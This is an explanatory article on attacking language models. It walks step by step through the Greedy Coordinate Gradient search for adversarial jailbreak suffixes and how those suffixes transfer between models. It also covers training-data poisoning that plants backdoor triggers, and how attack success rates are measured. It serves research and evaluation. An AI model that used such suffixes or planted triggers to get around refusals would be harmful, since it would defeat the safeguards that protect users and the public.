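# Gradient-based jailbreaks and planted trigger phrases in language models

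## Tokens, gradients and triggers

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers who turn one into a chat assistant also train it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is any input that gets an answer where the model would normally refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, but an attacker can also compute one by adding text after a request to a finished model and altering that text piece by piece until the model complies. The resulting text, which is often unreadable, is called an adversarial suffix. An attacker can also plant a string in advance by tampering with the model's training data, which is called poisoning, so that a chosen phrase later switches on a chosen behaviour. The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, the phrase is its trigger, and what the model then does is the payload.

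Gradient-based jailbreaks and planted triggers both come from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), attacks on spam filters date back to 2004, and researchers first used gradients effectively in 2013 to produce inputs that a neural network misclassifies. Gradient attacks and backdoors both appeared first in image classifiers, and text turned out to be harder to attack.

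### Text as numbers

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The models trained in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The pick is usually partly random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next.

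The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken after the ones before it. Suppose the input is "Describe the sky" and the passage of interest, the target, is "It is blue". If the model gives "It" a probability of 0.5, then "is" 0.4, then "blue" 0.25, the target as a whole has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that number:

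loss = −log p(target | input)

Here the loss is 3.0, which corresponds to a probability of e^−3.0, or about 5%. A loss of 2.3 means 10%, a loss of 0.1 means 90%, and a loss of zero means the model is certain to produce the target. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed the attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to minimize this loss.

Perplexity, which matters for defences, is e raised to the average loss per token. The three-token target above has an average loss of 1.0, so its perplexity is about 2.7, which means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and high for random strings. A model that gave every token in a vocabulary of 151,669 the same probability would have a perplexity of 151,669.

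### One gradient, two uses

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. Moving each number a little in the direction opposite its slope lowers the loss.

In training, the numbers to adjust are the model's weights, the billions of internal values that determine its probabilities. The text stays fixed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on needless refusals, writes the loss for training on example responses as

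L(θ) = −E[ Σ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

where θ stands for the weights, x for the prompt, y_t for the token at position t of the desired response, y_<t for the response tokens before it, and E for the average over the training examples. An attacker who searches for a suffix takes the same sum for a single target and swaps the roles. The weights θ stay fixed, and part of x, the suffix, becomes the thing to adjust. Nothing in the model changes. The attacker only looks for an input under which the model, as it stands, already gives the target a high probability.

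An attacker can follow gradients fairly directly with images, because a pixel's brightness can change from 0.500 to 0.502, a step too small for a person to notice. Tokens can't be changed in small steps like this. There is nothing between token 4,017 and token 4,018, and the two may be unrelated words, since the numbers are only positions in a list. NIST names this discreteness as one of the main obstacles in attacks on text, along with the need to preserve meaning.

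An attacker cannot try every suffix. With 151,669 tokens to choose from, there are about 10^103 possible suffixes of twenty tokens. Changing just one token of a given suffix allows about three million alternatives, and computing the exact loss for each takes a separate run of the model. Instead, the attacker can represent the token at each position as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a single one and zeros everywhere else, and take the gradient of the loss with respect to that list. This gives a slope for every possible replacement at once. The slopes only estimate the effect of a swap, because they describe a tiny change and swapping a token is a large one. Zou and colleagues note that earlier automated searches had struggled to break safety-trained models reliably. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the slopes to shortlist swaps and then computes the exact loss for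 some of them.

### Where a model learns to refuse

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of the later stages, describes as having knowledge without behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses, one better than the other. *RISA* (2026) recounts how InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made this recipe well known, learned from such pairs in two steps. First, a separate reward model learned to predict which response people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model towards responses with a high predicted score. A later method, direct preference optimisation, learns from the pairs without a reward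 model. Finally, many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as writing a program that must run. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

Models learn to refuse mostly in the middle of this sequence. In fine-tuning, developers add harmful prompts paired with refusals to the ordinary examples, and a few may be enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites a finding that when refusals made up about 5% of the data, models often responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. Preference training refines which requests the model refuses. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes pairing a refusal with a less suitable response to the same request, to teach the model which categories to turn down. However, according to *What Broke & Why*, developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training when they can check results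 directly.

Hu and colleagues pretrained their largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, for four and a half days on sixteen processors. They then spent under eight hours on fine-tuning with eight processors, 25 minutes on preference training with eight, and nine hours on reinforcement learning with four. Pretraining took roughly 94% of the processor time, and all the safety examples came afterwards. Commercial developers may divide their effort differently, but this order is usual, and Zou and colleagues describe safety training as an after-the-fact repair of a model that can already produce harmful content. Because the model already has the knowledge, a suffix only has to make an answer more likely than a refusal.

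Pretraining does affect refusal, though. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), the experimenters gave copies of a model either general web text or safety-related text for the last stretch of pretraining, before identical post-training. The copies given safety text lost less of their refusal during preference training, and also during reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, a task unrelated to safety. Later training can therefore erode refusal, and how fast it does so depends partly on pretraining. Whether later training also erodes a planted behaviour is still an open question, and it matters to anyone who poisons pretraining data.

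### What each attacker must control

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients from them, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST's definition of white-box also includes knowledge of the training data, and NIST uses "grey-box" for the cases in between, but a suffix search needs only the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. If a model is behind a commercial interface, the attacker can search for a string on a similar model and then try it on the target, where it may also work. A string transfers if it works on a request or model for which the attacker did not optimise it, and a suffix is universal if it works on many different requests.

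Planting a trigger requires no gradients. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, assume an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples and nothing else. The examples might be web pages that a developer later collects for pretraining, or fine-tuning data from an outside contractor, though Souly and colleagues concede that how practical the fine-tuning route is has been studied less. NIST adds that an attacker could also publish a tampered model and wait for others to build on it.

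| | String found on the target itself | String found on a similar model | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Nothing | Nothing | Part of the training data, or the weights of a model that others will build on |
| Between training and use | White-box access to the target | White-box access to the similar model | Nothing |
| At the moment of use | The text that follows the request | The text that follows the request | An input that contains the trigger |

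The last row shows why the two are easy to confuse. NIST mentions backdoors whose trigger works as a universal jailbreak. A user of either method then sends a harmful request plus an odd phrase and receives an answer, and the output alone would not show which method was used. A string found by search exploits a particular set of weights, and the developer did nothing to put it there. Retraining may stop it from working, but a new search may find another. A planted trigger is an association the model learns in training. The attacker has to choose it before the model exists, without knowing exactly how later training will affect it, and the developer could in principle have kept it out by checking the data.

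### What a success rate counts

The standard measure for both attacks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the attack produces the intended behaviour. A program called the judge usually checks whether each response shows that behaviour.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much an attack's measured success depends on the choice of scoring criterion. They ran GCG against Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model, on 50 harmful requests, and scored one response per request by three criteria. They also sent the requests without any suffix.

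| Criterion for success | Without a suffix | With a GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|
| The response contains no phrase from a list of refusals | 15 of 50 (30%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| A trained classifier rates the response as risky | 2 of 50 (4%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A language model finds the response specific and convincing, and not a refusal | 12 of 50 (24%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

The attack nearly always works by the first criterion, but by the third it works on one in three requests. The column without a suffix is just as important, because it shows that the suffix adds only five successes on the third criterion, which might be due to chance in a sample of 50. For this reason, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures every model on the same prompts with and without the attack.

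A list of refusal phrases is a poor test, since a response can avoid all of them and still be useless. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages that are rare in training data, 96.0% passed the first criterion and 2.7% passed the third, across three models. Many of the Vicuna responses they reviewed merely translated the request back into English. The other two criteria, the classifier and the language model, are not necessarily correct either. Each passes some responses that the other fails, and only independent labels for each response would show which one is wrong in each case.

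The damage from a faulty judge is calculable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result as

reported ASR = (true positive rate × true ASR) + (false positive rate × (1 − true ASR))

If an attack succeeds on 10% of prompts, and the judge counts 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures as successes, the reported rate is 9% + 18% = 27%. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that unreadable suffixes cause more of this overcounting than other attacks do, because they may produce rambling responses that a judge misclassifies as compliance.

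The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. Pass@k counts a prompt as a success if at least one of k sampled responses shows the behaviour. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and GCG 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and GCG had one. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack, 50 times each at a setting that makes the output unusually random, and recorded at least one success on 83% of them. Some of those requests were not really harmful, which complicates the figure, but the result still makes a high best-of-50 score weak evidence that an attack works.

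Researchers also use pass@k to score models that write code, counting a program as a success if it passes its tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses the measure this way and warns that inserting an observed rate into the formula above underestimates pass@k on average. The unbiased method is to draw n responses, count the failures, and subtract from 1 the chance that k responses picked from the n without replacement all fail. With one success in four responses and k = 2, that chance is one half, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%, while the naive formula gives 44%.

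For one backdoored model, Hu and colleagues report 92.7% for pass@32 and 50.9% for pass@1, the average share of single responses that show the payload. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance of producing the payload on each attempt, pass@32 would be almost 100%. The shortfall means that the model responds to the trigger readily on some prompts and hardly ever on others, which can't be inferred from either figure alone.

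A backdoor needs two further measures, because its maker wants it to stay hidden. Clean accuracy is how often the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Near-trigger accuracy is how often it behaves normally when the prompt contains a string that only resembles the trigger. Souly and colleagues used both in a harmless test in which a trigger made a model switch from English to German. Suppose 95 of 100 prompts with the trigger produce German, 99 of 100 ordinary prompts produce English, and 60 of 100 prompts with a lookalike produce English. The ASR is 95% and the clean accuracy 99%, but the near-trigger accuracy of 60% means the model also responds to strings similar to the trigger, so a user could set off the backdoor by accident. The attacker wants all three numbers to be high. A developer who tests a model only on ordinary prompts measures only clean accuracy, which stays high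 when a backdoor is well made.

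## The 2023 suffix attack: how a gradient guides a search over words

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published GCG, an automated search for suffixes that make safety-trained chat models comply with harmful requests. They wrote that the elements of the method had already appeared in very similar forms, and that combining them made it reliable. Most of the search procedure comes from three earlier papers, which used it on models that did not refuse requests.

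### From single letters to whole prompts

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. To find the most damaging typo by trial, they would have had to run the classifier once for every possible replacement of every letter in a story. Instead, they represented each letter as a one-hot vector, the list of zeros with a single one from the previous section, and took the gradient of the loss with respect to those vectors. This takes one forward pass, which runs the text through the network to obtain the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the slopes. Replacing letter a with letter b lowers the entry for a from one to zero and raises the entry for b from zero to one, so the estimate for the swap is

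change in loss ≈ (slope for b) − (slope for a)

In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P switched the classifier's label for a story about Soweto's centenary from World, at 57% confidence, to Science and Technology, at 95%. With several changes per story, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the stories.

Swapping whole words was harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements that were likely to preserve the meaning, and one or two such swaps fooled a film-review classifier on just 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. A suffix attack avoids this difficulty because the attacker adds words without changing the original request.

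Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, added words in this way to find a single string that would work on every input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of examples, listed the most promising tokens for each position, and compared these by their actual loss on the batch. One type of model they attacked decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. On pairs where the second sentence does follow, adding a single word in front of the second sentence cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. The words that worked matched known biases in the training data, so a string could work across inputs by exploiting a general bias in the model. Wallace and colleagues called their strings triggers, but they are not backdoor triggers, because nobody had planted them.

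Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the same kind of search for a helpful purpose. To find out how much fill-in-the-blank language models had learned in pretraining, they searched for extra words that made the correct answer more likely. With the best prompt they found, the model RoBERTa answered correctly on 91.4% of film reviews, compared with 85.2% for a prompt they had written by hand. At each step, AutoPrompt takes one position in the added text, uses the gradient to list the most promising tokens for it, runs the model once with each of them, and keeps the best. GCG works almost the same way, but it has a different target and makes one change to the search.

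### The target: an affirmative opening

Zou and colleagues target only the beginning of the response, an affirmative phrase that repeats the request. For a request for a poem about the sky, the target would be "Sure, here is a poem about the sky". The idea is that a model that has started like this will probably go on to give the answer, since a refusal would be an odd way to continue. They give two reasons for not targeting a complete harmful answer. A request usually has many possible answers, and the model may assign most of them a higher probability than the one the attacker wrote. An answer to one request also would not work as the target for another.

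The word "Sure" alone would be a still shorter target and easier to reach, but a suffix could make it likely by changing the subject, for example by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. Repeating the request in the target makes this shortcut much less useful.

Write r for the request, s for the suffix, and t₁ to t_H for the tokens of the target. The loss is

L(s) = −log p(t₁ … t_H | r, s) = −Σ log p(t_i | r, s, t₁ … t_{i−1})

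and the search looks for the s with the lowest L(s). This is the loss from the previous section, with the input split into request and suffix. A low loss only means that the model is likely to begin as intended. It may still refuse in its second sentence, so someone has to judge the response separately.

### One step of the search

A model looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, its embedding. Multiplying the token's one-hot vector by the table gives the same result, and the multiplication also works for mixtures, such as 0.99 of one token and 0.01 of another. No text corresponds to such a mixture, but the model can still compute a loss for it, so the loss has a slope in the direction of every token in the vocabulary. One backward pass computes these slopes for every position in the suffix.

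GCG then proceeds as follows:

1. At each position, it shortlists the tokens with the most negative slopes, which are the ones the gradient predicts will lower the loss most.
2. It draws a random sample of swaps from the shortlists of all positions, each of which changes a single token.
3. It runs the model on each sampled suffix and computes the exact loss.
4. It keeps the suffix with the lowest exact loss and computes a new gradient from there.

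The method is greedy because at each step it takes the best swap it has just tested and never goes back to the others. "Coordinate" refers to changing one position at a time.

A small example shows why the exact test is necessary. Suppose the target is "It is blue", as in the previous section, and the request "Describe the sky" now has a short suffix that gives a loss of 3.0. Token A is at one position in the suffix, and B and C are possible replacements. The slopes are 0.2 for A, −0.8 for B and −0.5 for C. The formula from *HotFlip* predicts a loss of 3.0 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 2.0 for B and 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 2.3 for C. The forward passes then give the true losses.

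| Token at this position | Slope | Predicted loss | Exact loss | Exact probability of "It is blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 0.2 | n/a | 3.0 | 5% |
| B | −0.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 7% |
| C | −0.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 15% |

GCG keeps C. A search that relied on the gradient alone would have chosen B and raised the probability of the target from 5% to only 7%. Between one token and another, the loss may level off or fall more steeply than the slopes suggest. Both predictions had the right direction, which is enough for making a shortlist. But if the search had shortlisted only one token, it would never have tested C.

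In the original experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens and each token had a shortlist of 256 replacements, giving 5,120 possible swaps per step. GCG tested 512 of them at each step, so 500 steps took 256,000 runs of the model for one suffix. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) counts 513,000 runs for a suffix optimised on two models at once, and estimates that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports 20 minutes per suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre processor. At that speed, separate suffixes for a hundred requests take about 33 hours.

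### Why fixing the position first does worse

At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position and uses all its forward passes to test swaps there. GCG uses the same number of passes to test swaps across all positions. Zou and colleagues call this a seemingly minor change and were surprised by how much it mattered.

Suppose a suffix has four positions, and the best available swaps at these positions would lower the loss by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.1. A method that picks a position at random lowers the loss by 0.35 per step on average, and by 0.2 or less in three steps out of four, however many tokens it tries. A method that tests swaps at all four positions can find the 1.1 swap in its first step. GCG tests all positions with about 26 tokens at each instead of hundreds, so it will sometimes miss the best swap. But if dozens of promising tokens have failed at one position, more tests there would probably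 help less than tests at other positions.

This is a reason to expect GCG to do better, but it doesn't show how much better. In the measured comparison, both methods ran for 500 steps with the same number of tests per step, so the difference in results can't come from extra computing time.

### Results on two open models

For their experiments, Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, a benchmark that later papers have used widely. One half consists of 500 harmful strings, 16 tokens long on average, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the string exactly. The other half consists of 500 harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. *HarmBench* reports that ten minutes of web searching per request turned up answers to half of 20 randomly chosen AdvBench requests. A high success rate on AdvBench therefore shows that a model's refusals can fail,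 but not necessarily that the answers give an attacker anything new.

The white-box tests used Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, two chat models with public weights. The optimised tokens made up the whole prompt in the tests with exact strings and followed the request as a suffix in the others.

| Test | Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | Vicuna-7B, GCG | Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
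| Exact harmful string (100 strings) | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| A separate suffix for each request (100 requests) | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| One suffix, on the 25 requests used to find it | 96% | 100% | 36% | 88% |
| The same suffix, on 100 held-out requests | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

Two other gradient-based methods produced none of the exact strings on either model.

Both methods succeed on nearly every request with Vicuna, so Llama-2 is the more informative test. On Llama-2, GCG has a modest lead when each request gets its own suffix and a large lead when a single suffix has to work for all of them.

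The exact strings are the best evidence that the search itself works, because a model is extremely unlikely to output a given 16-token string by chance and nobody has to judge whether the response was harmful. They are weaker evidence of how useful the attack is, because an attacker who already has the string gains little by making a model repeat it.

### One suffix for many requests

To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for several requests. Each request r_j has its own target, and the search lowers

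Σ_j L_j(s) = −Σ_j log p(target_j | r_j, s)

GCG adds the gradients in the same way before it makes its shortlists. Suppose there are five requests. A swap that lowers the loss by 2.0 on one request but raises it by 0.6 on each of the other four raises the total by 0.4, so it is a bad choice, though it would be excellent for the first request alone. A swap that lowers each of the five losses by 0.3 lowers the total by 1.5. By using the sum, GCG therefore favours tokens that help whatever the request is about.

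Two refinements keep the search from favouring some requests over others. GCG limits the size of each request's gradient before adding it to the others, so that one request with a large gradient can't dominate the shortlist. It also starts with a single request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues report that adding requests gradually worked better than optimising for all 25 from the start.

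A single suffix can work for such different requests because it does not have to include any of their content. The request supplies the topic, and the targets all begin with the same kind of phrase. For each request, the model either refuses or complies, and the suffix only has to shift that choice. Results on Llama-2 support this explanation. Success fell only from 88% on the 25 requests used in the search to 84% on 100 new ones, so the suffix had not merely adapted to the wording of those 25. Zou and colleagues also summed losses over several models, as well as over requests, to find suffixes that might work on commercial models whose weights they did not have.

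Surprisingly, a universal suffix did better on Llama-2 than suffixes optimized for individual requests, 84% against 56%. One possible reason is that the universal search uses more computation. It tests each candidate suffix on up to 25 requests and may run the model up to 6.4 million times, compared with 256,000 for a single request. Another is that a suffix optimized on one request can produce the target opening through some peculiarity of that request and still end in a refusal, which is less likely when the search uses 25 requests together. Universal suffixes don't always do better, however, since AutoPrompt did worse on Llama-2 with one suffix for all requests than with separate ones.

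### From 88% to 3% on the same model

Later papers report widely different success rates for GCG. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, list five for Llama-2-7B on AdvBench: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. They suspect that the randomness in the search explains most of the spread.

Some of the spread reflects different measurements rather than disagreement. The 88% is the success rate of a universal suffix on the requests used to find it. With a separate suffix for each request, Zou and colleagues report 56%, so a later paper that tests single requests and compares its result with 88% would show a 32-point gap even if it reproduced their result exactly. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis do not give the settings behind the four lower figures, and it would be a mistake to treat all five as measurements of the same thing.

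Chance can explain some of the remaining differences. A rate of 56% on 100 requests has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and a second test of similar size has its own margin, so 43% and 68% are compatible with 56%. The 23.7% figure is too far away. The randomness of the search should also matter less for separate suffixes than for a universal one, because luck averages out over a hundred searches, while a universal suffix comes from a single search that, if it goes badly, worsens the result on every request.

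Two benchmarks from 2024 documented their methods and tested GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Mazeika and colleagues measured a success rate of 31.8%. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, measured 3%, using a separate suffix for each request and the same number of steps and tests per step as the original experiments.

| Source | Requests | How the response counts as a success | GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat |
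|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, separate suffixes | 100 from AdvBench | A reasonable attempt to comply | 56% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | *HarmBench* requests | A fine-tuned classifier finds that the model complied or clearly tried to | 31.8% |
| Chao and colleagues | 100, of which 18 come from AdvBench | A large language model, Llama-3-70B, judges that it is a jailbreak | 3% |

Chao and colleagues attribute their lower figures mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge. Their own data give little support to the first reason, since they found that success rates were fairly consistent across the sources of their requests, AdvBench included. (With only three successes on Llama-2, they could hardly have seen a difference on that model.)

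The judge is the more likely explanation. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 300 responses and compared six automatic judges with the majority view. One judge, a rule that looks for refusal phrases, which they trace to Zou and colleagues, agreed with the experts on 56.0% of the responses and counted 64.2% of the failures as successes. GPT-4 agreed on 90.3%, and Llama-3-70B on 90.7%. With the phrase rule's error rates, the formula from the previous section gives an apparent success rate of 65% for an attack that truly succeeds 3% of the time. That probably overstates the rule's error, because 100 of the 300 items came from a set of harmless questions, which ordinarily get answers with no refusal. Its error rate on harmful requests alone may be much lower. It is also unclear how much the original 56% success rate depends on the rule, since Zou and colleagues define success as a reasonable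 attempt and allow for human judgement.

Even with better judges, which assess what the response contains, *HarmBench* and *JailbreakBench* report success rates for GCG on Llama-2 that differ by a factor of ten. Part of this gap may come from judging, since on the 300 labelled responses the *HarmBench* classifier counted 26.8% of the failures as successes and Llama-3-70B counted 11.6%. The rest could come from the requests or from details of the set-up that the success rates don't show.

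The length of the response is one such detail. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model generates can change the success rate by up to 30% when the judge works by matching phrases. This is probably because a short response may be cut off before the refusal begins. They let models write 512 tokens, while *JailbreakBench* uses 150 by default, and earlier papers followed no common standard.

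### Refusal words, model size and newer models

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same attacks with two judges, which isolates the effect of judging. One judge is the refusal-word test, which looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the other is GPT-4o, which decides whether the response is harmful. The researchers ran GCG ten times per prompt, on AdvBench and on a set of harmful programming requests written by GPT-4o.

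| Model | Parameters | AdvBench, refusal words | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Programming requests, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 93.3% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 68.7% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | not usable | 4.0% | 12.3% |

On AdvBench, the refusal-word test adds about 30 points to the measured attack success rate for both of the smaller models. A correction of that size would bring the original 56% on Llama-2 down to roughly the HarmBench figure, though the correction may differ between models. The test was useless for GPT-OSS-20B because this model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the reasoning rarely contains the standard refusal phrases even when the model does not comply.

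Tan and colleagues also conclude that GCG becomes less effective as models grow. They suggest that a larger model's loss is a more complicated function of its input, which makes good suffixes harder to find. Three models are too few to establish the trend, especially since they come from different developers and differ in training as well as size. The search was also much smaller than the original one, with 100 tests per step for 200 steps, or 20,000 runs of the model instead of 256,000. If larger models need a longer search, a short search of fixed length would make them look safer than they are.

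Mazeika and colleagues' data are better suited to this question because they compared models of different sizes within the same family. Across six families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, they found no correlation between size and resistance to attack. GCG succeeded on 31.8% of requests with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and on 30.2% with the 13-billion version. Differences between families were large, which suggests that a developer's training data and methods matter far more than the number of parameters. These results do not rule out an effect of size among very small models, including two of the three in the 2025 experiment, which have well under 7 billion parameters.

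Training may also explain why GCG does poorly on some newer models. When Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran their own version on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B, it succeeded about as often as sending the request with no suffix. They think developers now probably train their models to withstand well-known attacks such as GCG. But their version also stops early when it finds no improvement for a while, which they acknowledge may have lowered its success rate.

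## Transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect

To use GCG on a commercial model such as GPT-4 or Claude, an attacker has to run the search on open models and hope that the suffix transfers. Zou and colleagues tried this in 2023 and succeeded often on some commercial models but almost never on Claude 2. Researchers have since disagreed about how often suffixes transfer, partly because they tested different models and counted successes differently.

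### The 2023 test

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes. Two came from separate runs of the search, each on both Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. For the third, they added two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. Each run used 25 harmful requests. They then tested the suffixes on five commercial models with 388 other requests.

| What the model receives | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
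|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The request and an instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The request and the best single suffix | 47.4% | 34.5% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| The request with several suffixes in turn, counting any success | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

These figures come from the paper's results table, which is a better source than the running text because it separates the rates by model and by method. The introduction reports up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a later summary reports 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

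The suffixes clearly had an effect, since Claude and PaLM-2 refused every request that came without one. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of requests without a suffix and 34.5% with the best one, an increase of 26.5 percentage points. On Claude 2, the 2.1% rate amounts to only about eight of 388 requests.

Transfer is surprising because the target receives the suffix as text. If its vocabulary differs from Vicuna's, it splits that text into a token sequence that the search never tested. Even so, Zou and colleagues report success rates close to 100% on several open models not used in the search, though the rate was much lower on ChatGLM-6B. The suffixes had no advantage on Pythia-12B because the instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" already worked nearly every time.

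The differences between the commercial models are harder to interpret. Zou and colleagues suspect that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's responses. They also noticed an apparent filter in Claude's chat interface, which blocked some requests before they reached the model and may have lowered the attack's success rate. A black-box test measures the whole service, including any filters and hidden instructions, so a low success rate does not prove that the model itself resists the suffix.

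### Counting any success

The last row of the table is an ensemble score. For each request, Zou and colleagues tried up to four strings, the three suffixes and a longer one that joined them, and counted a success if any worked. This is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker can achieve, provided that the attacker can recognise a success and the company does not block the account after the failures, but it does not measure how well a single suffix transfers.

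An ensemble score depends on how much the suffixes' successes overlap. Suppose three suffixes each work on 30 of 100 requests. If they work on the same 30, the ensemble scores 30%, and if they share none, it scores 90%. On GPT-4 the ensemble score is only 12.4 points above the best single suffix, so the other strings worked on few additional requests. The gap on GPT-3.5 is much larger, but most of it comes from the joined string, which scored 79.6% alone.

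PaLM-2's score also depends on the number of responses collected. For GPT and Claude, the experimenters turned off the randomness in the output and collected one response per string. For PaLM-2, they left it on, checked eight responses per string, and counted a success if any of the eight complied. With four strings, PaLM-2 had up to 32 chances to comply with each request. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a model that complied in 3.3% of its responses would score 66% over 32 attempts. The real average was probably higher, because some requests are easier than others and repeated successes on the easy ones add nothing to the score. Even so, PaLM-2's 66.0% is not comparable with GPT-4's 46.9% and does not show that PaLM-2 was more vulnerable.

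The single-suffix row is closer to a measure of transfer, but it is also biased. For each commercial model, it reports the result for the suffix that worked best on that model, which an attacker could identify only by trying them all.

### Transfer rises, then falls

Zou and colleagues also tested suffixes from different stages of one search run, on the two Vicuna and two Guanaco models, against black-box models. In the first half of the run, the loss on the source models dropped steeply and the suffixes succeeded more often on the black-box models. In the second half, the source loss levelled off and success on the black-box models declined.

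They interpret the decline as a sign of overfitting. A search overfits when it exploits peculiarities of the examples it works on, so that results improve on those examples and get worse elsewhere. Here the examples include the source models. Early in the search, a swap that makes refusal less likely lowers the loss a lot, and may do the same in other models that learned to refuse in a similar way. Once the source models tend to comply, the remaining gains are small. For instance, raising the probability of the target opening from 90% to 95% lowers the loss by only 0.05. A swap can achieve that by matching details of the source models that other models do not share.

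*AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on a defence against transfer, reports a similar pattern across requests. Suffixes with a higher final loss worked more often on requests that were not used in the search. The loss on the source model is therefore a poor guide to how well a suffix will transfer. When a company tests its own model with suffixes from open models, a failed attack may only mean that the suffix had overfitted.

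### Thirteen open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tried to repeat the 2023 result on 13 open models to see how general it was. The "triggers" in the title are optimised suffixes, not backdoor triggers. They preferred open models because a company may have patched a commercial model against known suffixes, or added filters, without saying so.

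The study used three combinations of source models from the earlier work: Vicuna-7B alone, the two Vicuna models, and the Vicuna and Guanaco models together. It generated three suffixes from each combination and averaged the results. It used the Llama-Guard classifier to label each response as harmful or not, and measured success as the increase in harmful responses compared with the same requests without a suffix, counting any decrease as zero. It also tested transfer on the same 25 requests used in the search, which should make success easier.

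The results were still poor for most targets. The suffixes had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but hardly any on OpenChat-3.5-7B. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-β, the average rise was zero. These three belong to the only families in the set whose developers had used preference training for safety.

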